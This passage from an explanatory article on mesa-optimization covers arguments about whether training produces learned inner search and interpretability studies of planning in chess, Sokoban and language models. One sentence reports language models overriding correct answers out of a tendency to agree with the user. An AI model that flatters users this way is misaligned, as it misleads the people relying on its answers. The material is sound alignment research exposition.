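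A response tuned for one case is no help in another, so each case gets only $(P-f(x))/N$ bits of tuning. The network's own search happens afresh in every case and contributes all $x$ bits each time. If training finds the division that gives each case the most bits, then

$$x^{*}=\operatorname{arg\,max}_{x}\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x \qquad\text{where } f(x)\le P$$

One more bit of run-time search helps in all $N$ cases, so it is worth $N$ bits of tuning. Training should therefore keep improving the search until the next bit would require more than $N$ bits of tuning.

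The paper doesn't specify $f$. For illustration, let $P$ be 10,000 and $f(x)=x^2$, so that each further bit of search uses more of $P$ than the last. The total then rises with $x$ until $x=N/2$, but $x$ can't exceed 100, because $f(100)$ uses all of $P$.

| Cases ($N$) | Best $x$ | Tuning per case | Total per case | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
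| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With two cases, inner search is hardly worth building. With 200 or more, the whole budget goes to search, and each case gets 100 bits no matter how many we add. In a network of fixed responses, each case gets fewer bits as the number of cases grows. Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in biology. Evolution has to spread its tuning over all the situations a plant might meet, so the plant's responses must be simple, whereas an animal with a nervous system can work out a response to the situation it is in.

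A network also has limited time to compute, which limits $x$. If $x$ could be at most 10 bits, a network facing 1,000 cases would get 10 bits from search and 9.9 from tuning. That is still twice as good as tuning alone, but far below 100.

Under this model, developers could make inner search less likely by training separate systems for narrow tasks, which keeps $N$ small, or by writing a search into the system by hand, so that the network gains less from learning one.

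### If every kind of case needs its own search

In the model, $f$ doesn't depend on $N$, so building a search takes the same amount of work whether it has to handle two cases or a thousand. The paper's justification for this assumption is that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever one applies it. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the version of this argument published on LessWrong, called the assumption "blatantly false" for real optimizers, including humans. Real optimizers depend on knowledge of their surroundings. For example, finding the longest route through a network of roads is very hard in general, but easy if all the roads are one-way and no route leads back to its start. A search that exploits this fact works quickly on such networks and fails on others. Whatever builds the optimizer has to supply that knowledge, and has to supply more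 of it to cover more kinds of cases.

One of the paper's authors agreed that $f$ must vary somewhat with the environment. He expected environments to differ mostly in how much optimization they need, and much less in how hard it is to build an optimizer. The reader had the opposite intuition, "quite strongly", and they did not resolve the disagreement.

A diverse environment favours inner search only to the extent that one search can serve many cases. Suppose that every case needed its own search, so that search used $Nx^2$ bits instead of $x^2$. The best $x$ would then be half a bit at every $N$ in the table, and search would add only a quarter of a bit. With 1,000 cases, the total would be 10.25 bits instead of 100.

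The assumption that each case requires a completely different policy is also doubtful. Another reader pointed out that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, did well at many tasks with the single policy of predicting the next piece of text. When cases overlap like this, tuning for one improves the others, so a long list of tasks may amount to a small $N$. The number of cases is also partly a matter of choice, because we can divide an environment coarsely or finely, a point conceded in one of the paper's footnotes.

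We also can't read $P$ off a training run. When a reader asked how many times gradient descent halves the search space, someone suggested measuring the share of all possible weight settings that have a loss at least as low as the final one. This is Yudkowsky's measure again, and it has the usual baseline problem, because a weight can be any number and the share depends on how we choose to count the settings. We can therefore use the model to predict whether a change in the environment favors more or less inner search, but not to calculate how much a real network will do.

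A much older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *The Evolution of Learning* (1990), the philosopher David Chalmers ran an evolutionary search over formulas for changing the connections in a single-layer neural network. He scored each formula by how well networks that used it learned a range of tasks. The search produced the delta rule, which is gradient descent for a network of this kind, so one optimization process had produced another. Formulas that evolved on only a few tasks tended to do badly on new ones, while a more varied set of tasks favoured general learning rules. But Chalmers had decided in advance that the genes would encode a rule for changing connections and that the network would apply it repeatedly, so evolution only had to find the formula.

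### Short programs and fast programs

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training could produce a system that searches even if it only ever involves one task. They imagine training a system to output a path through one long, complicated maze. If the maze has 10,000 junctions with two exits each, a list of the right turns takes 10,000 bits, while a program that can solve any maze by searching might take only a few thousand. A training process that favours short descriptions could therefore produce the search program instead of the list.

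Training favours simplicity in some respects. Developers often penalize large weights, a network's size limits the complexity of the functions it can represent, and networks seem to fit simple functions more readily than complicated ones. Evolution is under much stronger pressure towards simplicity. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to list the strength of every connection in a brain with roughly 100 trillion of them, so it has to contain compact instructions for a brain that develops and learns. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel, and note that deep learning has no such funnel because gradient descent sets each weight directly.

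*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) argues that the compression argument relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. The usual formal measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, regardless of how long the program takes to run. For example, the essay suggests that the shortest sorting program may be bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Sorting a pack of 52 cards this way would take about $8\times10^{67}$ shuffles on average.

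Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. A network has a fixed amount of computation and memory. The essay's example is a network limited to 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Within these limits, a shorter program has no advantage, because gradient descent searches for the weights that give the best answers. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for running a better set of rules.

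A network's limited computation restricts how much optimization it can get from search, which we can measure in bits. If evaluating one candidate takes 1% of the network's computation, the network can compare at most 100 candidates. Choosing the best of 100 random candidates provides about 6.6 bits of optimization. A learned rule that excludes 99% of the options in advance provides the same amount and might take far less computation.

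Hubinger and colleagues partly agree, since they expect a penalty on running time to favour work done in training. They also conjecture, in what they call speculation, that the smallest circuit of simple logic gates that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer, nor can the circuit with the fewest steps in sequence. The two sides disagree more about which of these pressures is stronger in gradient descent than about their effects.

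*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* also allows for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes. These have few regularities to learn, so rules of thumb offer no advantage over search, and a slight preference for simplicity could favor search. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* invented a game in which rules of thumb work even less well. The one-player version begins with a random string of characters. Each turn, the player adds an A or a B, and a computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled version that looks random. The player wins if the first bit of the string is 1 after ten turns.

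Guessing wins this game half the time. A player who works out both possible results of the last turn wins three times in four. Looking two turns ahead raises this to 15 in 16, and three turns to 255 in 256. No known shortcut can replace this lookahead. The start must be random, because with a fixed start the player could memorize one winning sequence of ten letters. The reader meant the game as an answer to someone who thought a large enough set of learned rules could do anything a tree search could. That person replied that the claim was about "realistic" tasks, which they didn't yet know how to define.

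Realistic games offer some support for the bundle of rules. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, Go and shogi, can search accurately through future positions because programmers gave it each game's exact rules. The best-known systems for the video games StarCraft and Dota played extremely well without such a simulator or a hand-written tree search. The same commenter observed that search helps in new situations only if a system knows which options it has, what each would lead to and how good that would be. A learned searcher might get any of these wrong.

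Wentworth used "search" more broadly, for any method that accepts problems from a broad class and returns a plan for each, even if it compares few candidates. He and the essay's author were therefore partly disagreeing about what the word means. But Wentworth also gave two reasons to expect trained systems to contain a general method: some rules of thumb help with a very wide range of problems, and search is recursive, since solving a large problem produces smaller ones. A general method is more likely to be worth the network capacity it takes up if the network can reuse it on many subproblems.

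Another reply was that simple behaviours take up more of the space of weights. A short description leaves many details open, so many settings of the weights fit it, and a search from a random starting point is more likely to end at one of them. The author answered that gradient descent seems biased towards functions with a small norm (a measure of size), which need not have short descriptions. If a model is just a square grid of numbers, for example, the only full description of its behaviour is generally the grid itself. The two did not agree on how closely real networks resemble this example.

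### Whether small steps can lead to a search

A search algorithm might be the best use of a network's weights and still never appear in training. Gradient descent only makes small improvements, so it needs a path to the algorithm along which the loss falls at nearly every step. Hubinger and colleagues call this condition reachability. They worry that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. The hashing game has this problem, because a network that computes half of the hash correctly still plays no better than chance.

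A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a mechanism works only if two weights are both large, so that the loss is $(1-w_1w_2)^2$. If both weights start at 0, both slopes are zero and gradient descent never changes them, because raising either weight alone doesn't reduce the loss. If both start at 0.1, each slope is about −0.2, so the weights rise together and the mechanism develops. If ten weights have to work together and all start at 0.1, each slope is about −0.000000002, a hundred million times smaller. Parts that depend on each other can grow at the same time, but the more parts there are, the smaller the initial slopes.

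The unfinished essay *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argues that search is particularly hard for neural networks to develop because it needs loops. Searching usually means repeatedly proposing an option and evaluating it. Biology already provides repetition, since a cell can use one gene thousands of times and a neuron can fire for decades, so a single mutation can introduce a process that repeats. In an ordinary network, data pass through each layer once. To evaluate ten ideas in turn, the network would need ten copies of the evaluating machinery, and gradient descent would have to build each one. If so, search isn't compact in a network even if it is compact in a programming language, and the compression argument is much weaker.

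The essay's author stopped writing after finding an experiment that seemed to refute the argument, in which a simplified network had learned a variant of gradient descent, but later decided that the experiment was too artificial to settle the question. The argument also has other weaknesses. It describes gradient descent as improving one weight at a time, but each step moves all the weights together, as in the two-weight example. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also apply the same weights at every position in a text, so in principle they could evaluate several candidates side by side without a loop.

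Language models also have a loop outside the network. They generate text one piece at a time, running the same weights again for each piece with the earlier text as input. A model can therefore write down a plan, criticize it and try a different one, and gradient descent doesn't have to build a separate copy of the search machinery for each round. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way at length before they answer. Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 that the ability to save and recall information would favour mesa-optimizers, because it gives a system more time to compute.

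The same considerations affect how much we can learn from human evolution, the standard example of an optimization process that produced optimizers. Selection and gradient descent are more alike than they look. Physicists have shown that a network that undergoes very small random mutations, and keeps them according to their effect on the loss, changes on average as it would under gradient descent. The important differences are in what the two processes change and how they test those changes. Evolution changes genes, which an organism uses repeatedly, and tests each mutation over a lifetime of varied situations. Gradient descent changes weights, and computes what would help on particular training examples before averaging over a batch. Gradient descent may therefore create less pressure for a general method. However, over a long training run, changes that help with a single example tend to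 cancel out, while changes that help with many examples accumulate.

Search might also develop as a by-product of learning to predict people. People often act as optimizers, so a network that predicts them may have to represent how they weigh options, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could reuse that machinery to make its own choices. One reader questioned whether being able to reason about a process means being able to carry it out. A system that can reason about photosynthesis can't photosynthesize, and one that can reason about arithmetic may need different machinery to do sums. Optimization could still be an exception, since predicting a good chess player's move more or less requires finding a good move. One of the authors conceded that the argument was quite speculative and probably doesn't apply to most training objectives.

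### Lookup tables and the agent structure problem

All these pressures depend on details of the training process. Some researchers have asked for a more general result. In 2019 Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth described a version of the question and offered a bounty for progress on it. He hoped for what he calls a selection theorem, which would select the systems in a large class that behave in a certain way and establish something about how they work inside.

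Altair took up the problem in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). He uses "agent behaviour" to mean, roughly, steering events towards a specific target and away from their default course, which is what measures of optimization power are meant to capture. Agent structure would be something like a model of the world and a part that plans.

We can't infer a system's structure from its behaviour alone, because a lookup table, like the one for noughts and crosses, can match a searching program move for move without containing a planner. In principle, we could make such a table for any agent by writing down what it would do after every possible sequence of observations, but the table would usually be enormous. If an agent makes one of two possible observations at each step, then after 100 steps the table needs an entry for each of $2^{100}$ possible histories, which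 is more than ten times the number of atoms in a car.

Nobody could build this table, but a theorem about all possible policies would have to cover it. The conjecture therefore needs a limit on size, or a claim about what is probable. *Agent structure problem*, a page on Dovetail's wiki, takes the second option and says that a system with agent-like behaviour *probably* has agent-like structure. One way to interpret "probably" is to imagine drawing programs at random, where each additional bit of length halves a program's chance of being drawn. A planner of 10,000 bits would then be vastly more likely to be drawn than a table of $10^{30}$ bits that does the same thing. But gradient descent doesn't draw programs this way, so a result based on this kind of sampling might not apply to trained networks.

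Another problem with a limit on size is that it could exclude a complete table but allow ten thousand overlapping rules of thumb, which take up far less space and might cope with most of the situations that a planner could. To exclude them, a theorem would have to show that so few rules can't do well in so many environments. This depends, as in the toy model, on how much the cases have in common. Altair led a team of six on the problem at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, in early 2024. The project was too short to find and prove a theorem, so the team worked on questions such as what a "planning module" could look like, how it would relate to search and what exactly a heuristic is. Dovetail still calls the problem a "pre-formal conjecture".

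### World models that a policy reveals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result about one part of the structure, the world model. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of the goals it is given, anyone who can see its policy can work out from it how the environment responds to actions.

The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose the mouse on the icy floor, which ends up where it intended three times in four, could understand instructions. An experimenter offers it two ways to succeed: it can bet that at most $k$ of 100 attempts to go right will work, or that more than $k$ will. The experimenter arranges the goals so that the mouse's first action shows which bet it has taken. A mouse that always makes the better choice will bet on "more than $k$" while $k$ is 74 or less and on "at most $k$" from 75 upwards.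 The experimenter can infer the probability of 0.75 from where the mouse switches, without anyone watching a single attempt. Repeating this for every action in every position recovers the rules of the whole environment.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. Let $\delta$ be the agent's failure rate, which means that its chance of achieving any goal in the set is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $n$ be the largest number of steps, or subgoals, that a goal can contain. If an action really leads to a certain result with probability $p$ and the estimate from the policy is $\hat p$, then

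$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a result that happens half the time, with $n=201$ and a failure rate of 10%, the estimate is off by at most about 0.05. A lower failure rate or longer goals make the bound tighter. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is only good at goals a single step away, its policy need not contain any information about these probabilities.

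The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The environment must have fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another. Above all, the agent must do well on every goal in the set, including peculiar ones like the mouse's bets, which hardly anyone would use in training. A system that excels only at chess doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't show that it contains a model in this sense.

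A system can also have a world model without searching. The theorem concerns what an observer can extract from a policy, so it applies equally to a giant lookup table with a good action for every goal and situation. The table contains a world model in the sense that an experimenter can recover the probabilities from its entries for the bets, but it doesn't predict anything or compare options. Even a network that explicitly predicts the results of actions might use its predictions in a fixed rule, much as Demski's missile uses its model of the target. A planner does need such predictions to compare plans. To show that a network also searches, we would have to find the part of its computation that produces several options and chooses among them by their predicted results.

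## Do trained neural networks search for themselves?

If a network searches, researchers should find representations of several candidate options inside it, such as moves or routes, along with some evaluation of them. Altering either should change the output. For example, erasing the leading candidate should make the network choose a different one. Researchers need to test these effects because a network's activations, the numbers its units pass to each other, can contain information that doesn't affect the output.

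Researchers often look for candidates with a probe, a small separate program trained to read one particular fact from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the fact. To test whether the network uses the fact, researchers overwrite some activations partway through a calculation and check whether the output changes as expected.

Even a plan that passes both tests may not come from a search. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They use "search" only for a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. By these definitions, a commuter who follows a memorized route has a plan but did not search for it that morning.

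Most of the experiments use games, where the right answers are known and programmers have written searches by hand, so researchers have some idea what to look for.

### Strong chess without a search program

Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, chooses moves by searching through future positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of Stockfish's skill a network could learn without a search program. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each estimate. The estimates would have taken about 24 years if done one at a time. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. This is amortized optimization, because Stockfish did the searching beforehand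 and training stored an approximation of the results in the network.

During a game, the network rates every legal move and a simple program plays the best one. In fast games against humans on Lichess, it reached grandmaster level, with a rating of 2895 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so it could not have memorized most of the answers. In a tournament between programs, its rating was 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move.

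The network had trouble finishing games it was winning. In a very strong position, several moves could have an estimated winning chance of nearly 100%. The network had no memory of its earlier moves, so it might begin one route to checkmate and then switch to another, and it sometimes drew or even lost as a result. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five had estimates above 99%.

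These results don't settle whether the network does anything like a search internally. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a network with more layers has room for more rounds of a repeated calculation, such as a search. In their tests of small networks with the same number of weights, one with 4 layers solved 40.5% of the puzzles and one with 16 layers solved 81.3%, but 32 layers were no better than 16. This is consistent with internal search, but also with a long chain of rules of thumb in which later rules use the results of earlier ones.

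### Looking ahead inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a tree search that programmers wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the engine's policy network without the tree search. The policy network chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers, and without the search it is about as strong as Ruoss and colleagues' network. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so experimenters can test which squares' activations store a piece of information.

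Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a smaller, weaker version of Leela does not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to take it, and White checkmates with a rook. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before it sacrifices the knight.

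They tested this by *activation patching*. They ran the network on the puzzle and again on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, to target whatever Leela did beyond simple rules. Then they copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. At layer 10, copying the square where the third move would end was typically enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, would have lowered it only to about 37%.

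They also found a component that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. The connection is a single number among about 1.5 million similar ones. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect large enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. They then trained a probe to predict the third move, and it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

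This is strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares different lines, which they would call search. They also chose difficult positions that Leela solves, so they cannot say how often it looks ahead in ordinary games.

The two chess results are compatible. Ruoss and colleagues showed how well a network can play without a search program around it. Jenner and colleagues found part of a search-like process inside a similar network, and they suggest that the network Ruoss and colleagues trained may also have learned to look ahead.

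### Several moves at once

More recent studies have looked for the missing comparison. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though a probe decoded the seventh poorly. He collected 609 puzzles with two first moves that Leela rated about equally. When he disturbed Leela's activations at the square where the third move of one line would end, the first move of the other line often became more probable.

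We would expect this if the network worked out both lines and compared them. However, the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, so anything that counts against one move automatically makes the others more probable. The experiment shows that the network represents two futures, but it may not compare them in a separate step.

Cruz also found that different components matter in different types of position. The component that Jenner and colleagues discovered matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and when checkmate follows. Another component is more active in long lines without checkmate. The same patterns seem to apply early and late in a line, which suggests something more general than a memorized sequence. Cruz concludes that his results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

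In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation through the whole of BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with simpler ones made of *features*, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. They then listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7.05% of all the features on either list. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.63%. Switching off a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move.

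In one example from Lin and colleagues, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to an unrelated pawn capture. When they copied the "defended by an enemy rook" feature onto the square of the pawn that the queen would take, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. When they instead switched off the feature that detected a white pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability rose to 90.6%.

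The network therefore calculates reasons for and against several moves in parallel, and changing one of those reasons changes the move it chooses. But a program that tried every legal move and checked the result would have found this checkmate at once. We would also expect separate pathways from a large collection of rules that each favour or oppose particular moves. Lin and colleagues call their finding parallel reasoning, which is a weaker claim than search.

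### Correct answers that the network does not play

Looking ahead does not always determine Leela's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to each layer to see which move it would play if the calculation stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the right move and the final layer replaced it. Using criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

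The look-ahead mechanism was still working in these puzzles. The network represented the third move, and the connection that Jenner and colleagues found still affected the probability of the correct first move. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. To test this, they pushed the activations in a direction that gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had missed but failed on 129 that the original had solved, so the preference for safety helps in some positions.

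Leela has another output that estimates who will win. Sandmann and colleagues used it to compare the position after the correct move with the position after the move the network chose, and it rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of forgotten puzzles. A program that made this comparison would therefore usually have corrected the mistake. The full engine solves these puzzles if it has enough time to search.

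These results limit what we can predict from finding a search inside a network. Even a complete search's answer might be only one influence on the output. Sandmann and colleagues mention related findings in language models, where a correct answer can be read from the middle layers but later layers replace it because of false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

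The most complete account of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner may be stuck for good. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network for this game, and trained it by reinforcement learning without giving it a planner or a model of the game's rules. However, its design includes a loop that runs the same three layers three times before each move.

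DRC solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move, which an experimenter provides by showing it the opening position several times without carrying out the moves it chooses. Guez and colleagues took this improvement as a sign of planning, but it could have other causes, so later researchers examined the network's internal workings.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to read which direction the network would later push a box from each square. The probe was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. When they altered the activations to indicate a different direction, the network's next move changed to match in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the indicated move would have left a box stuck. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if at least one of the alternative directions worked.

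At the start of some levels the agent walks in circles, which gives its network more rounds of calculation before the agent makes a push that it cannot undo. The plan in the network's activations changes 60% faster while the agent circles than at other times.

This is a plan that affects behaviour, but in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues did not find search as they defined it. They found no mechanism that compared complete plans, and a probe for the value of each plan failed. The benefit of extra time also did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and select the best.

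Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a broader definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They then changed the agent's activations to represent "never go here" along the short route and the correct direction of travel at the start of the long one.

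| Change to the plan | Success with learned directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent walks the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The agent pushes the box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These figures are for the third layer, where both changes worked best. The random changes in the first row succeeded surprisingly often, but their success rate varied widely between attempts. Bush and colleagues also found that readable plans appeared at about the same point in training as the ability to benefit from extra calculation.

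Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which a probe first reads a direct but impossible route and then, a few steps later, a longer one that works. These examples show that the plan changed but not what caused the change, so describing the network as "realizing" that the route is blocked goes beyond the evidence.

### How the Sokoban network builds a route

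Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found much of the cause, and showed in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the plan can be read without a probe. The network's memory consists of grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square of the level. Many channels stand for a direction. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

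The network builds a route in several stages:

1. It places short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
2. Learned patterns of weights extend each piece by a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase its last few steps.
4. Where two pieces of path conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

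Suppose a box is six squares to the left of its target in an open corridor. One piece of path grows right from the box while another grows left from the target, so they meet after three extensions instead of six. If a wall is in the way, the network erases the blocked end and a different route can grow. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight.

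To check that these channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information the channels had stored from earlier steps. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other channels. They also multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. The network could then solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on levels of 10 by 10. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same kinds of channels and weights.

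By the criteria at the start of this section, this comes close to a search. The network represents several possible path segments at once, obstacles count against them, the stronger ones win, and changing them changes what the agent does. Perhaps researchers failed to find a value for each plan in 2024 because a path's strength serves as its score. But these scores belong to path segments, and nobody has found a step in which the network assigns values to whole plans and picks the highest.

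The mechanism is also less general than a search program. It can handle new arrangements of walls, boxes and targets because these are part of its input, but the rule that boxes belong on targets is built into the weights. Changing any single part of the network would not make it plan for a different goal, such as keeping boxes off the targets.

The loop probably made this mechanism easier to learn, since the network can use the same weights for every extension. The loop may not be essential, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network that lacks one. They leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

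### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Researchers have also studied whether networks learn to run gradient descent themselves. A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers do this by carrying out steps of gradient descent on the examples.

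Their clearest case is linear regression. The prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs, $(x_i, y_i)$, and the network has to predict the output for a new input $x$. An ordinary program could start with a weight of zero and take one step of size $\eta$ down the slope of the squared error, $\frac12\sum_i (wx_i-y_i)^2$. The new weight is $\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction is

$$\hat y=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

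A transformer's attention mechanism compares the current item with earlier ones and adds up information from them, in proportion to how well they match. Suppose the earlier items are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the current item is a new input $x$. In a simplified form of attention, the match can be $x_i x$ and the information can be $y_i$. Adding up the products $y_i x_i x$ and multiplying by the step size then gives the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on a linear model whose weight starts at 0. For example, if the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and the step size is 0.2, gradient descent moves the weight from 0 to 2 and predicts 6. Attention gets the same answer by adding $0.2\times2\times3$ and $0.2\times4\times6$, without calculating the weight.

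Von Oswald and colleagues trained simplified transformers on problems like this and found that the transformers behaved almost exactly like the construction. In 2023 they extended the claim to networks that predict the next item in artificial sequences, and called the result mesa-optimization.

Critics replied that a formula can match a step of gradient descent without being a general method for finding slopes. If we measure errors by their absolute size instead of their square, a step of 0.2 from zero moves the weight to 0.6, and the prediction is 1.8. The attention formula still gives 6, because no part of it represents the measure of error. Read strictly, Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, so the network is not an optimizer under that reading.

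A network that switched between several measures of error depending on its prompt would be more like a general optimizer, but it is hard to say how many measures it would need to handle to count as one. The experiments fix the measure of error in advance, so they do not show how a real language model might work out from its prompt what counts as a good answer.

Another objection applies even if the network does run gradient descent. That procedure fits a prediction to supplied examples and does not compare the consequences of different actions. Jenner and colleagues call this kind of learning "algorithmically quite distinct from look-ahead". An internal procedure that reduces squared error is an optimizer in one sense, but most worries about mesa-optimizers concern systems that choose actions for their effects on the world.

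### Planning a rhyme

Large language models are much harder to study than game-playing networks, and there is less evidence about what they do within a single pass. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model's activations represented "rabbit" before it had written any of the second line. It then wrote a line that led up to that word.

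When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but did not rhyme. The planned word therefore affects the words before it. As with Leela's third move, this shows that the model looks ahead and uses what it finds, but not that it scores several possible lines and picks the best.

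### Search outside a single pass

A system can search even if no single pass through its network does. For example, in the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's policy network alone was rated 2292, while Leela with a tree search that simulated 400 continuations per move was rated 2858. A 566-point gap means that the stronger player should score about 96% of the available game points. The best chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for the full Leela engine, on a different scale from the tournament's.

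Written reasoning can do a similar job for a language model, since each pass takes in what the model has already written. If a user asks for the shortest route between two towns, the model can write down one route, add up the distances, do the same for another and compare the totals. The text stores both routes, so no single pass has to represent both in full. The text also contains the user's objective. The whole process therefore meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer more clearly than Leela's policy network does.

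A model that can run programs could open the lock with 20 switches by writing a few lines of code that try all 1,048,576 settings. The model, the program and the lock would together carry out an exhaustive search, though the model might know nothing about locks beyond what the user told it. No pass through the network would compare two settings, so someone who examined only the network's activations would miss the search.

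Reinforcement learning can encourage this kind of behaviour without anyone programming a search. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025 that sometimes stops partway through its written reasoning to correct a mistake. Sandmann and colleagues describe such models as guiding a search through possible chains of thought, much as Leela's policy network guides which moves its tree search explores.

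A search that a model writes out in its reasoning is easier to inspect and test than one inside the network, because the candidates and evaluations are in words. An experimenter can change "this road is closed" to "this road is open" partway through the reasoning and see whether the model chooses a different route. Without such a test, a list of options is weak evidence of search, because the model's activations might have determined the choice before it wrote the list.

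Being able to search in writing does not guarantee good results. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* found no language model that had reached competition-level chess through written reasoning as of April 2026. It names OpenAI's o3, which won a 2025 exhibition between language models, as the best at chess among models that reason this way. A search depends on good suggestions and accurate evaluations, and a chess engine can examine far more positions than a model can describe in words.

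Training a network on the results of run-time search can also change what it does without searching. Leela's training program has the full engine play against itself, records how often the tree search examined each move, and trains the policy network to predict these frequencies. The next version of the network then suggests better moves before any search begins. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning has a similar effect, because it makes the chains of thought that led to correct answers more probable. At first, a model may need many attempts to solve a kind of problem, but after more training it may write down the right approach immediately.

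## Does the product pursue the goal it was selected for?

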